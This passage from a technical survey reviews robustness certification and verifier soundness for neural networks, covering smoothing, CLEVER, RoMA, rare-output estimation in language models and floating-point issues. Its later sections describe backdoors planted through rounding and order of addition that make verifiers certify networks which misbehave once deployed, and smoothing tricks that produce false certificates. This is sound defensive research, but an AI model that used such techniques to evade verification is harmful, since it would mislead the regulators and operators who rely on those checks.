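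According to their theorem, the thresholded classifier gives the same output for a certified pixel throughout the radius. The proof supports only the weaker claim that the leading class stays the same. Suppose there is one pixel, σ = 1, and f returns A for inputs below 0.7 and B for inputs above it. At x = 0, A has a probability of 0.758, so a threshold of 0.75 certifies it with a radius of 0.67. At x = 0.6, A still leads, but its probability is 0.54, so the classifier abstains. As with PREDICT, an attacker may be able to make the classifier abstain within the certified radius.

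### Fewer abstained pixels

Networks often confuse related classes, so *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) replaces some abstentions with broader labels. If a pixel's votes are split between "car" and "truck", the paper's method, AdaptiveCertify, may certify the pixel as "vehicle". The method uses an independent first sample to choose how broad each pixel's label should be, so the choice doesn't bias the later test.

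A certifier could avoid abstention by labelling every pixel "everything". Anani and colleagues therefore measure certified information gain, which gives a correct label less credit the more classes it covers. With 19 classes, a correct specific label scores 1, and a correct label that covers four classes scores 1 − log 4/log 19, or about 0.53. Abstentions and wrong labels score 0.

| Dataset | Abstained, SegCertify | Abstained, AdaptiveCertify | Information gain, SegCertify | Information gain, AdaptiveCertify |
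|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% | 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ACDC, street scenes in bad conditions | 21.8% | 16.4% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| PASCAL-Context | 20.6% | 16.1% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 21.7% | 14.2% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Abstentions fell by between a fifth and a third, but information gain rose by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the abstention rate alone would make the improvement look much larger. Many of the difficult pixels lie where objects meet. On Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of boundary pixels and 5.1% of the others. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies SegCertify's abstention rule to maps that show which pixels influenced a classifier's decision.

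Other researchers certify how many pixel labels an attacker can change at once. SegCertify checks each pixel as if the attacker could devote the whole permitted change to it, but the attacker has to use the same altered image against every pixel. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) adds less noise near the pixels being labelled and more noise further away. An attacker then has to divide the permitted change among different parts of the image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method took 153,600 samples and about 20 minutes per Cityscapes image.

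Massena and colleagues avoid sampling by extending noise-free networks, whose outputs can change only at a limited rate as the input changes, to segmentation. Each pixel gets its own certified radius, and the squares of these radii limit how many pixels' labels a single attack can change. If every pixel has a radius of 0.1, an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can change the labels of at most 100 pixels, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. Certifying a 1,024 × 1,024 image takes less than 0.1 seconds. Sampling noise never forces the network to abstain, but the bound is conservative, so the true number of pixels whose labels an attacker can change remains unknown.

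Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, mark each pixel as "robust", "non-robust" or "unknown". Their guarantee applies to the original network, but it holds only for most perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution, with a stated confidence. They use "unknown" in two senses. Their definition applies it to a pixel whose label changes under some perturbations but not others, which would be a proven violation of robustness. Their algorithm applies it whenever the classes' computed score ranges overlap, even though the label may never change.

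## Statistical estimates with no bound on their error

If 100 random inputs to network B all pass, the zero-failure bound shows with 95% confidence that at most 2.95% of inputs fail. The observed failure rate, 0%, is a statistical estimate, because it comes with no bound on its error. The true rate is 0.5%, so the estimate is closer than the bound, but nobody could know that from the 100 runs.

A number is an estimate if it has no stated error chance α, or if its α is valid only when this particular network satisfies an assumption that nobody has proved. It is also an estimate if α doesn't apply to the final claim. Papers sometimes report the significance level of an intermediate test, or error bars from repeated runs, but neither limits an error that all the runs share.

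### CLEVER: estimating the steepest slope

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed CLEVER, a score that estimates how far an input can move before the classifier might change its answer. It is based on a theorem. Let g(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of one rival, and let L be a local Lipschitz constant, which means that within radius R of x₀, moving by a distance d changes g by at most Ld. The rival then cannot overtake the predicted class within a distance of

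min(g(x₀)/L, R).

The smallest such distance over all rivals is safe. With a proven upper limit on L, this would be a proof of robustness, like the five-run proof for network A.

The smallest valid L is the size of the largest gradient of g in the region, which is hard to compute for a large network. CLEVER estimates it from samples:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in the region, compute the size of the gradient at each, and keep the largest.
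2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these maxima.
4. Use the upper end as L and report g(x₀)/L, or R if that is smaller.

The largest gradient in a sample can't exceed the largest in the region, so using it directly would tend to overstate the safe distance. The fit is meant to correct this, and its justification comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of a growing sample, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. The theorem doesn't bound the error at 1,024 samples. Strictly speaking, it doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because their gradients take only finitely many values, so the maximum of a large enough sample is almost always the largest value itself, with no spread left to fit.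 Weng and colleagues tested the fit, and for nearly all their images the test did not reject it, but such a test cannot detect steep slopes that none of the samples hit.

For network B at x = 0, the margin is 1 and the true L is 100, so the theorem gives a valid safe distance of 0.01. As with PGD's random restarts, there is about a 37% chance that 100 sampled points all miss the slope. If they do, every sampled gradient is zero and the estimate of L is 0. CLEVER then reports the largest radius it allows, R = 1, although counterexamples begin at 0.99. The standard 512,000 samples would find this slope. But if the slope covered only 1/512,000 of the region and were correspondingly steeper, there would again be about a 37% chance that all the samples miss it.

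Attacks can expose some overestimates, because a counterexample at a given distance proves that the safe distance is smaller. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the ℓ2 score exceeded the distance of a known counterexample on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues call the excess fairly small. For two other ImageNet networks the share was at most 4%, and for ℓ∞ scores it was zero.

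Some results on smaller networks are worse. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average score against the runner-up class was 0.599, but an attack succeeded with an average change of only 0.262. On a digit classifier, replacing the ReLUs with capped versions raised the average score against the least likely class from 1.257 to 3.312, while the attack's average distance fell slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349. A ReLU at its cap has zero gradient, so masked gradients may explain the higher score.

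### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Weng and colleagues call CLEVER "an efficient estimator of the lower bound", but Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample places a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, for example one that rounds each input value to one of 255 levels. This barely changes the network's answers, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the network as constant. The theorem doesn't cover functions that jump, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The theorem then applies, but if the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss them all, and CLEVER gives no warning that they have.

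In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input, and who can therefore compute gradients as if a staircase were not there. Athalye and colleagues did this in their attacks. Weng and colleagues tested the approach on an ImageNet network that first rounded each colour to 3 bits or applied JPEG compression. The average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without either step, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer inflated it. They also introduced a second-order score, which uses the gradient at x₀ and the largest curvature in the region, and they estimate that curvature from samples too.

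They concluded that these results "remedy the concerns", but still described CLEVER as "a score of estimated lower bound". The remedy works for masking that the designer knows about. But network B has no extra layer to bypass, and its gradients are correct at every sampled point. The estimate fails because no sample lands on the slope. Goodfellow's objection stands because neither paper gives an α for the score.

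### Multilevel splitting

A failure with a probability of one in a hundred million is too rare for most evaluators to find by plain sampling. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such probabilities by multilevel splitting, which reaches the rare event in stages:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and compute the margin at each.
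2. Keep the tenth with the lowest margins, and set the highest margin among them as the current level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by 1,000 random steps, rejecting any step that takes its margin above the level.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0.

The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. For example, eight rounds that each keep a tenth give an estimate of 10⁻⁸. If no failure exists, the level never reaches 0, so the program stops once the product falls below a chosen cut-off and reports an estimate of zero.

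Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal verifier had already established that 172 were false and 328 true. Multilevel splitting found a counterexample to every false property and estimated the probability of a violation as zero for every true one, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs took about three minutes and missed eight of the false properties.

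When the estimate is above zero, the method has found actual counterexamples. When it finds none, Webb and colleagues write, it is "only providing a statistical estimate of unsatisfiability". The share of images with an estimate of zero is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, as accuracy under attack is.

The method is provably unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is correct, but only if the random sampling at each level is perfect and the margins don't pile up at a single value. A finite number of steps only approximates perfect sampling. On network B, 99% of the inputs have a margin of exactly 1, so the first level is 1, every input survives and the published procedure repeats forever. Discarding ties would fix this on network B, since about 100 of the 10,000 inputs would already be on the slope. But on a network with a much narrower slope, all the inputs could start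 on the flat part, where the margin doesn't indicate which way to move.

Webb and colleagues recommend the method for failures that arise by chance. They warn that, against an adversary, it may miss counterexamples that occupy too small a share of the region.

### Assuming that the scores follow a normal curve

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) also considers random perturbations rather than attacks. It randomly alters an image perhaps 1,000 times and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong class each time. If a statistical test finds no significant departure from a normal distribution, RoMA fits one to these values and uses it to estimate the probability that the confidence exceeds a threshold. In one example, the mean was 0.499 and the standard deviation was 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of perturbations should push the confidence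 past it.

Only 1,282 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images initially passed RoMA's normality test. For the rest, RoMA applies a Box-Cox transformation, which raises the values to a fitted power, and tests them again. If the transformed values also fail, RoMA returns no result. In one experiment, it returned a result for about 90% of images.

The normality test's significance level, 0.15, does not limit the chance that the final probability is wrong, although Levy and Katz write that the test "guarantees the soundness" of the results. Suppose the values follow a normal curve except that one perturbation in 100,000 causes a confident mistake. A thousand samples will miss all such perturbations 99% of the time. The sample will then look normal, and the fitted curve may put the failure rate at one in a billion. With no failures in 1,000 samples, the valid 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.30%,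 so any smaller figure depends on the assumed curve. That curve cannot be exactly right, because confidence lies between 0 and 1 and a normal curve has no limits.

Levy and Katz report average failure rates from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats, which are high enough to estimate without fitting a normal curve. They could have counted failures directly on 1,000 perturbed copies of each of a category's 1,000 test images. Hoeffding's inequality would then have shown, with 95% confidence, that the true average rate was at most 0.12 percentage points above the observed one.

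Later papers build on RoMA. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) combines the results for many images into a score for each category, "up to some small bounded statistical error". That bound covers the error from choosing the images, but not errors in the individual results. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) applies RoMA to language models and reports agreement within 1% with an exact counting method wherever that method finished within 24 hours. This is useful evidence about common failures, but a method that reported 0% for a true failure rate of 0.8% would also agree within 1%. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes RoMA for regulating AI risk and describes RoMA's output as "the exact probability" of crossing the threshold.

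Regulators may require very low failure rates. For example, Levy and Katz cite an aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a failure probability is at most one in a billion, plain sampling would need about three billion samples without a failure.

### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimators on problems where they could check the answers. They fed random text to small language models with one to four layers and asked how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top choice. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, with 4.3 billion runs per model and type of text. Each estimator could use only about 65,000 runs.

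Two of the estimators use importance sampling, which samples more heavily where failures are likely and then corrects for this. On network B, for example, we could sample only from [0.9, 1], which is 5% of the region. About 10% of these samples fail, and 10% of 5% is 0.5%, the true share. But the method is unbiased only if every failing input can be sampled. Sampling only from [−1, −0.9] would always give an estimate of 0%.

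The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary runs. The first fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The second, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the model's internal state in each run into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, which turns 65,000 states into 4.3 billion. QLD assumes the two parts are independent.

The table shows typical error factors, converted from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors, which are measured on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 5 means an estimate is typically about five times too high or too low.

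| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined states (QLD) | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, one token position at a time | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

These figures make the methods look better than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs using the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would know in practice. They needed some adjustment because many estimates were zero, and zero has no logarithm.

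Importance sampling did better than extrapolation here, but it has to find inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model computing a cryptographic hash. Finding such an input is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of the output's probability. Extrapolation could work in such cases.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied multilevel splitting to the internal states of the same models. For all three, this method had a smaller squared error on the logarithmic scale than QLD. QLD did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu say that theirs is "not a formal safety-certification method", partly because it samples from a fitted distribution and may produce states that no real text would cause. They also note that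 the reference values are uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of about 48%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a larger model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. They alter its internal activations to create a less safe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. Their results matched those of plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimates are unbiased and converge as the sample grows, but a small sample will probably miss any kind of harmful answer that the altered model gives rarely and the original gives more often.

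### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how likely the worst of many future queries is to produce a harmful output. They measure this probability, p, for each of 100 to 1,000 test queries and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and extend it to as many as 90,000 queries. Extreme value theory predicts a straight line if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, another of the three families above.

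In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 72% of forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of 10 of the true value. The share was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

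Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but adversaries who adapt to the model would violate this assumption.

### Asymptotic guarantees and untested assumptions

An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in nearly every run. For example, a method that returns 0 in 99% of runs and 100 times the true value in the rest is unbiased. Convergence has a similar weakness, because the estimate eventually becomes accurate but the user doesn't know when to stop. None of the methods in the table comes with a valid α for its final number.

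| Method | Does more sampling lead to the right value? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | Yes, for L | The samples reach the steepest slopes |
| Multilevel splitting | Yes, with enough random steps | Margins do not pile up at one value |
| Importance sampling | Yes | The new distribution covers every failure |
| RoMA | Only if the assumption is true | Normal scores, perhaps after rescaling |
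| QLD | Only if the assumption is true | Independent parts of the internal state |
| Forecast from the ten worst queries | Only if the assumption is true | A Gumbel tail and unchanged queries |

When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling.

### Ranking models and directing searches

Estimates can reveal differences between models that a small test misses. Angell and colleagues asked several models 313 harmful questions. When each model gave its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When each model answered every question 10,000 times, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Importance sampling reduces the computation needed to measure such rare answers. A ranking is reliable only if the estimator's errors are similar across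 models, and they were not when CLEVER scored the digit classifier whose ReLUs had a ceiling.

Evaluators can also use estimates to decide where to search. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap between a CLEVER score and an attack's result may mean that a stronger attack exists. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two models should generate test queries on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100. A wrong choice wastes computing time but does not invalidate any harmful output the search finds.

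## Soundness on paper and in running software

A "holds" verdict guarantees that a running network satisfies its property only if:

1. the algorithm is sound for a network that computes with exact real numbers,
2. the verifier program carries out the algorithm correctly, and
3. the deployed network behaves like the network that the verifier analysed.

Published soundness proofs usually cover only the algorithm.

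### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

Showing that a verifier's "holds" verdict is false requires a counterexample. Many verifiers run an attack before they attempt a proof, so they already catch the easy counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to have counterexamples that attacks miss. They planted each one near the edge of the region by moving every input coordinate at least 98% of the permitted distance.

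The training had two conflicting goals. The network had to score a wrong class slightly higher than the correct one at the planted point, and resist PGD everywhere else. The target for the wrong class's lead was at most 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier to find. Training on new attack inputs tended to undo the progress on old ones, so the training used all the attack inputs from the last 300 passes through the data.

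The resulting benchmark, SoundnessBench, has 26 small networks, each trained with ten planted counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues kept only the cases in which neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps found a counterexample, which left 206 of the 260. In the two networks they examined more closely, the nearest correctly classified input was on average less than 0.001 from the planted point, so an attack has a very small target.

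Each of these 206 properties is false, so any "holds" verdict is a mistake. Three of the four tools tested made such mistakes.

| Verifier | False "holds" verdicts | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 when splitting neurons, 7 when splitting inputs | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 when splitting neurons, 4 when splitting inputs | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh networks and vision transformers |
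| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and outputs the mean of the values inside it. The width of the window and the distance it moves at each step are separate settings, which are equal only if the windows fit together edge to edge. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which treated the two settings as always equal. They differed in the benchmark's pooling networks, so the library produced invalid bounds without any warning. Its developers used the test cases to fix the error, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

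Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT could not have reliably revealed this error, because both used the same faulty code. SuperSimple, the basic tool from the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA. When several verifiers agree, a reader should check how much code they share.

No tool returned a false "holds" for the 16 ReLU networks without pooling or attention layers, which contain 137 of the 206 counterexamples. This is some reassurance about the most common kinds of network, but the tools had few chances to return a false "holds" because they often reached no verdict within the 100-second limit. For the networks with three convolutional layers, α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting proved only 17.5% of the benchmark's ordinary properties, which have no planted counterexample.

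### Marabou's perfect score and solver faults

In the 2023 competition, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of small vision transformers. Marabou returned "holds" for every property in it. Zhou and colleagues report that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

The competition was unlikely to catch the fault through counterexamples, because the proposers had already removed the images for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded. No participant found a counterexample for the remaining images. Some of Marabou's answers may have been right, since a faulty proof can reach a true conclusion. When Kaulen and colleagues ran the benchmark again in 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of its 200 properties, more than any other tool, and again nobody found a counterexample.

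Marabou's developers suspect that its false verdicts on SoundnessBench came from its interaction with the quadratic-programming engine of Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

Verifiers that depend on optimization solvers also inherit the solvers' numerical errors. Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed a network to trigger such errors, and Szász and colleagues tested several verifiers on it. MIPVerify (Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier), MN-BaB and RefinePoly gave wrong verdicts, but DeepPoly and DeepZ, which only propagate bounds, did not. MN-BaB's "holds" verdicts are therefore not sound for every network. Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB to measure certified accuracy in *CTBENCH*. The attack doesn't show that their figures are wrong, because they did not train their networks to cause numerical errors.

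### The order of addition

Double-precision numbers have 53 significant bits, so just above 2^53 they include only even whole numbers. A computer that works from left to right therefore rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53 and calculates 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 as 0. Reordering the terms as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

Every neuron adds up many products. The order of these additions can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network handles at once. On parallel hardware, it can change from one run to the next.

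This can make a true property false in practice. Suppose a program computes the margin of network A in single precision as

2^24 + 0.5 − 2^24 + ReLU(x) − x.

On paper, this is the same function as before, with a minimum of 0.5. But the program rounds 2^24 + 0.5 to 2^24, so its margin is 0 for every x from 0 to 1, which violates the property.

Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic done this way always contains the exact result. It also contains the deployed program's result if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and precision as that program, but it may not if the order differs. For 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, a verifier that works from left to right gets the interval [0, 2], which contains both possible results, 0 and 1. A verifier that calculates 2^53 −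 2^53 + 1 gets exactly 1 and misses the 0 that a program working from left to right can return.

Zonotopes and CROWN-type bounds have the same problem. Adding the numbers in order of size doesn't solve it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the real-number network, and practically sound if it correctly bounds every output the deployed program can produce.

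### Behaviour that appears only after deployment

To test verifiers for practical soundness, Szász and colleagues modified a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. They added a neuron whose output depends on the precision or the order of addition. Certain outputs activate a hidden part of the network that changes the classifier's answers and lowers its accuracy to 0.11%. They then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images.

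| What activates the hidden behaviour | Configurations that missed it | Tested deployments that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 0 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

The eight deployments in the last three rows combined two software libraries, two types of processor and two batch sizes. In one case, changing only the batch size activated the hidden behaviour. On a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, the easy version classified 0.11% of images correctly when they arrived one at a time, but 98.11% in batches of ten.

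Every configuration missed at least two of the planted behaviours. The precision result most clearly matters in practice, because nine of the ten failures concern a network that goes wrong in any ordinary single-precision deployment. The importance of the hardest version is more debatable, since none of the tested deployments activated it. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still detect it, because it is hard to list every order that a complex system might use. An operator who controls the exact order could reasonably disagree. For the two harder versions, exact arithmetic produces the normal behaviour, so a "holds" verdict can be correct for the network on paper but wrong for the program.

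Jia and Rinard (2021) had already used rounding to attack verifiers. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions.

These backdoors require an attacker who can choose the network's weights, but rounding can matter even without such an attacker. Szász and colleagues cite Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025), who produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations.

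### Rounding and formally verified certifiers

Some certifiers are simple enough for their developers to prove the program itself correct. Tobler and colleagues did this for a certifier of globally robust (GloRo) networks. The certifier calculates a limit on how fast the margin can change and certifies an input if the margin is too large to reach 0 within the radius. It uses exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but it assumes that the network doesn't make any either.

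Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, expected rounding errors to be very small in networks with such limits, because these networks do not amplify them much. The certifier's limit is also usually too high, which leaves some room for error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether that is enough.

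For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the radii researchers normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a PGD search over 8-bit images found no counterexample to any certificate.

Murray then changed the digit classifier's weights to add 1,000,000 to the value of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect again in the output layer. On paper, the two changes almost cancel, and the certifier's limit on the slope stays the same. In single precision, numbers near 1,000,000 are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the original values. For example, 1,000,000 + 0.4 becomes 1,000,000.375, and subtracting 1,000,000 leaves 0.375.

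The altered classifier still had 98.33% accuracy, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples. Voráček and Hein's expectation was right for ordinary training, but it fails if an adversary supplies the weights.

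Murray's own certifier keeps the limit on the slope and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region. It rejects all the certificates that his counterexamples refute and still takes only milliseconds per input. The extra bound reduces certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks he tested. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10, but measuring the network in double precision recovers most of it.

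### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Smoothing certificates can also fail because of rounding, for a reason unrelated to their error allowance, α. Voráček and Hein give an example with one input, x. Let a = 210/255, and let the base classifier f return 1 if

(x − a) + a = x,

and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, f always returns 1. In floating-point arithmetic, subtracting a and adding it back may change the last digits of x.

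The computer produces a noisy copy of a by adding noise to a and rounding, so the copy almost always passes the test. A noisy copy of 0 is just the noise, which often fails because it has finer digits than the test can preserve. The classifier f can therefore often distinguish the two kinds of copy.

With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, f returned 1 for practically every noisy copy of a. A Hoeffding bound then certifies a radius of 1.26, and the tighter Clopper-Pearson bound gives 1.9. But at the input 0, which is about 0.8 from a and so inside both radii, f returned 1 for 46% of the noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier g returns 0. The certificate is therefore false, and drawing more samples would only increase the evaluator's confidence in it.

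The smoothing theorem relies on noisy copies of nearby inputs being hard to tell apart. After rounding, two similar images may share almost no possible noisy copies, because each of the thousands of colour values in a copy gives another clue to which image it came from.

Voráček and Hein used this to construct a two-class classifier for CIFAR-10 images. On 1,000 test images, it has a certified accuracy of 100% at an ℓ2 radius of 3, even though every image has a counterexample within a distance of 1. They warn that a company that knew a regulator's test images could use this trick on those images and an ordinary classifier on all other inputs.

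Their fix is a different smoothing procedure for inputs with a limited set of values, such as 8-bit images. It assumes only a source of fair coin flips and adds almost no computation. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, the new certificates were very similar to the old ones. As with Murray's results, the known serious failures come from networks designed to exploit rounding.

### How the competition catches false verdicts

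In the yearly competition, the penalty for a wrong answer is 15 times the reward for a correct one. A tool that guesses "holds" therefore gains on average only if the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 16. The burden of proof is on the tool that reports a violation, so the organizers penalize a "holds" only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false "holds" earns the same 10 points as a correct one.

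A false report of a violation is much easier to catch. In 2026, a late bug in the tool Agate produced invalid counterexamples, which its developer says contributed to the tool's last-place finish.

Some benchmarks have known answers. One translates 100 logic formulas, half of which have a solution, into networks. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly. The competition also includes a version of SoundnessBench, and the designers of the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark kept some images with counterexamples to help expose unsound tools.

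### When contradictory answers both score

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. They published two sets of results. The strict version required an exact violation on the organizers' computer, while the tolerant version accepted a violation to within 10⁻⁶.

Tolerance can make a correct proof look wrong. If a network's minimum margin is 0.0000005, its property holds, but an input with that margin can still count as a counterexample under the tolerant rule.

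The choice had a large effect on some scores.

| Benchmark and tool | "Holds" verdicts | Points, strict | Points, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| SoundnessBench, CORA | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |
| CIFAR-100, NNV | 190 | 1,900 | −1,140 |

All 50 properties in that year's SoundnessBench were false by design. The strict rule still gave NeuralSAT and CORA points for 30 "holds" verdicts, while α,β-CROWN got points for reporting a violation of every property. On CIFAR-100, NNV came first under the strict rule and last under the tolerant one, which counted 19 of its verdicts as wrong.

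The number of answers scored as incorrect on the main benchmarks rose from 7 to 58 under the tolerant rule. These counts exclude SobolBox, whose developer does not claim that its "holds" verdicts are sound. At least the 30 incorrect answers on SoundnessBench were real mistakes, but others may not have been. For example, the tolerance itself could have caused PyRAT's two penalties on a camera-motion benchmark.

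Under the compromise Ladner and colleagues adopted for 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted input region, and the organizers run it in a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the tool that found it earns its points and any tool that answered "holds" receives a penalty. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool earns its points but nobody receives a penalty. Two contradictory answers can therefore both score, and a false "holds" receives no penalty if every known counterexample is borderline. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so it cannot determine whether the property is violated in exact arithmetic in such cases.

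### Checkable proofs and other remedies

When a proof-producing verifier returns "holds", it also supplies evidence that a separate program can check. For network A, this evidence could be the two cases on either side of x = 0, each with its minimum margin of 0.5.

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region and repeats the arithmetic, using exact fractions if necessary. It doesn't depend on how the verifier found the cases. A bug in the search can then cause a false "holds" only if the checker also fails, and the checker can be a much simpler program. But the proof may be very long, because it has to account for every case, and verifiers such as Reluplex can need more than a million splits.

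Isac and colleagues (2022) developed a verifier that produces such proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that the method is tied to one verifier, so it cannot be used to check most other tools. Duong and colleagues (2025), who include NeuralSAT's developers, have also worked on generating and checking proofs. Even a correct proof that assumes real-number arithmetic would not cover rounding in the deployed network.

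A formally verified certifier removes the need to check each answer, but its guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, as the false certificates from Tobler and colleagues' program show. Murray used the Rocq proof assistant to check the theory that accounts for rounding, but the program he ran is a separate Python implementation that nobody has formally verified. The program handles fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory excludes smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

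Murray knows of only one other public tool, ERAN, that accounts for floating-point rounding in networks of this size. In single precision, ERAN's fastest method lost most of its certificates on most of his networks because its allowance for rounding was so large. ERAN also includes DeepPoly, which missed two of the behaviours that Szász and colleagues planted. A claim of "floating-point soundness" therefore needs to specify the precision and orders of addition it covers.

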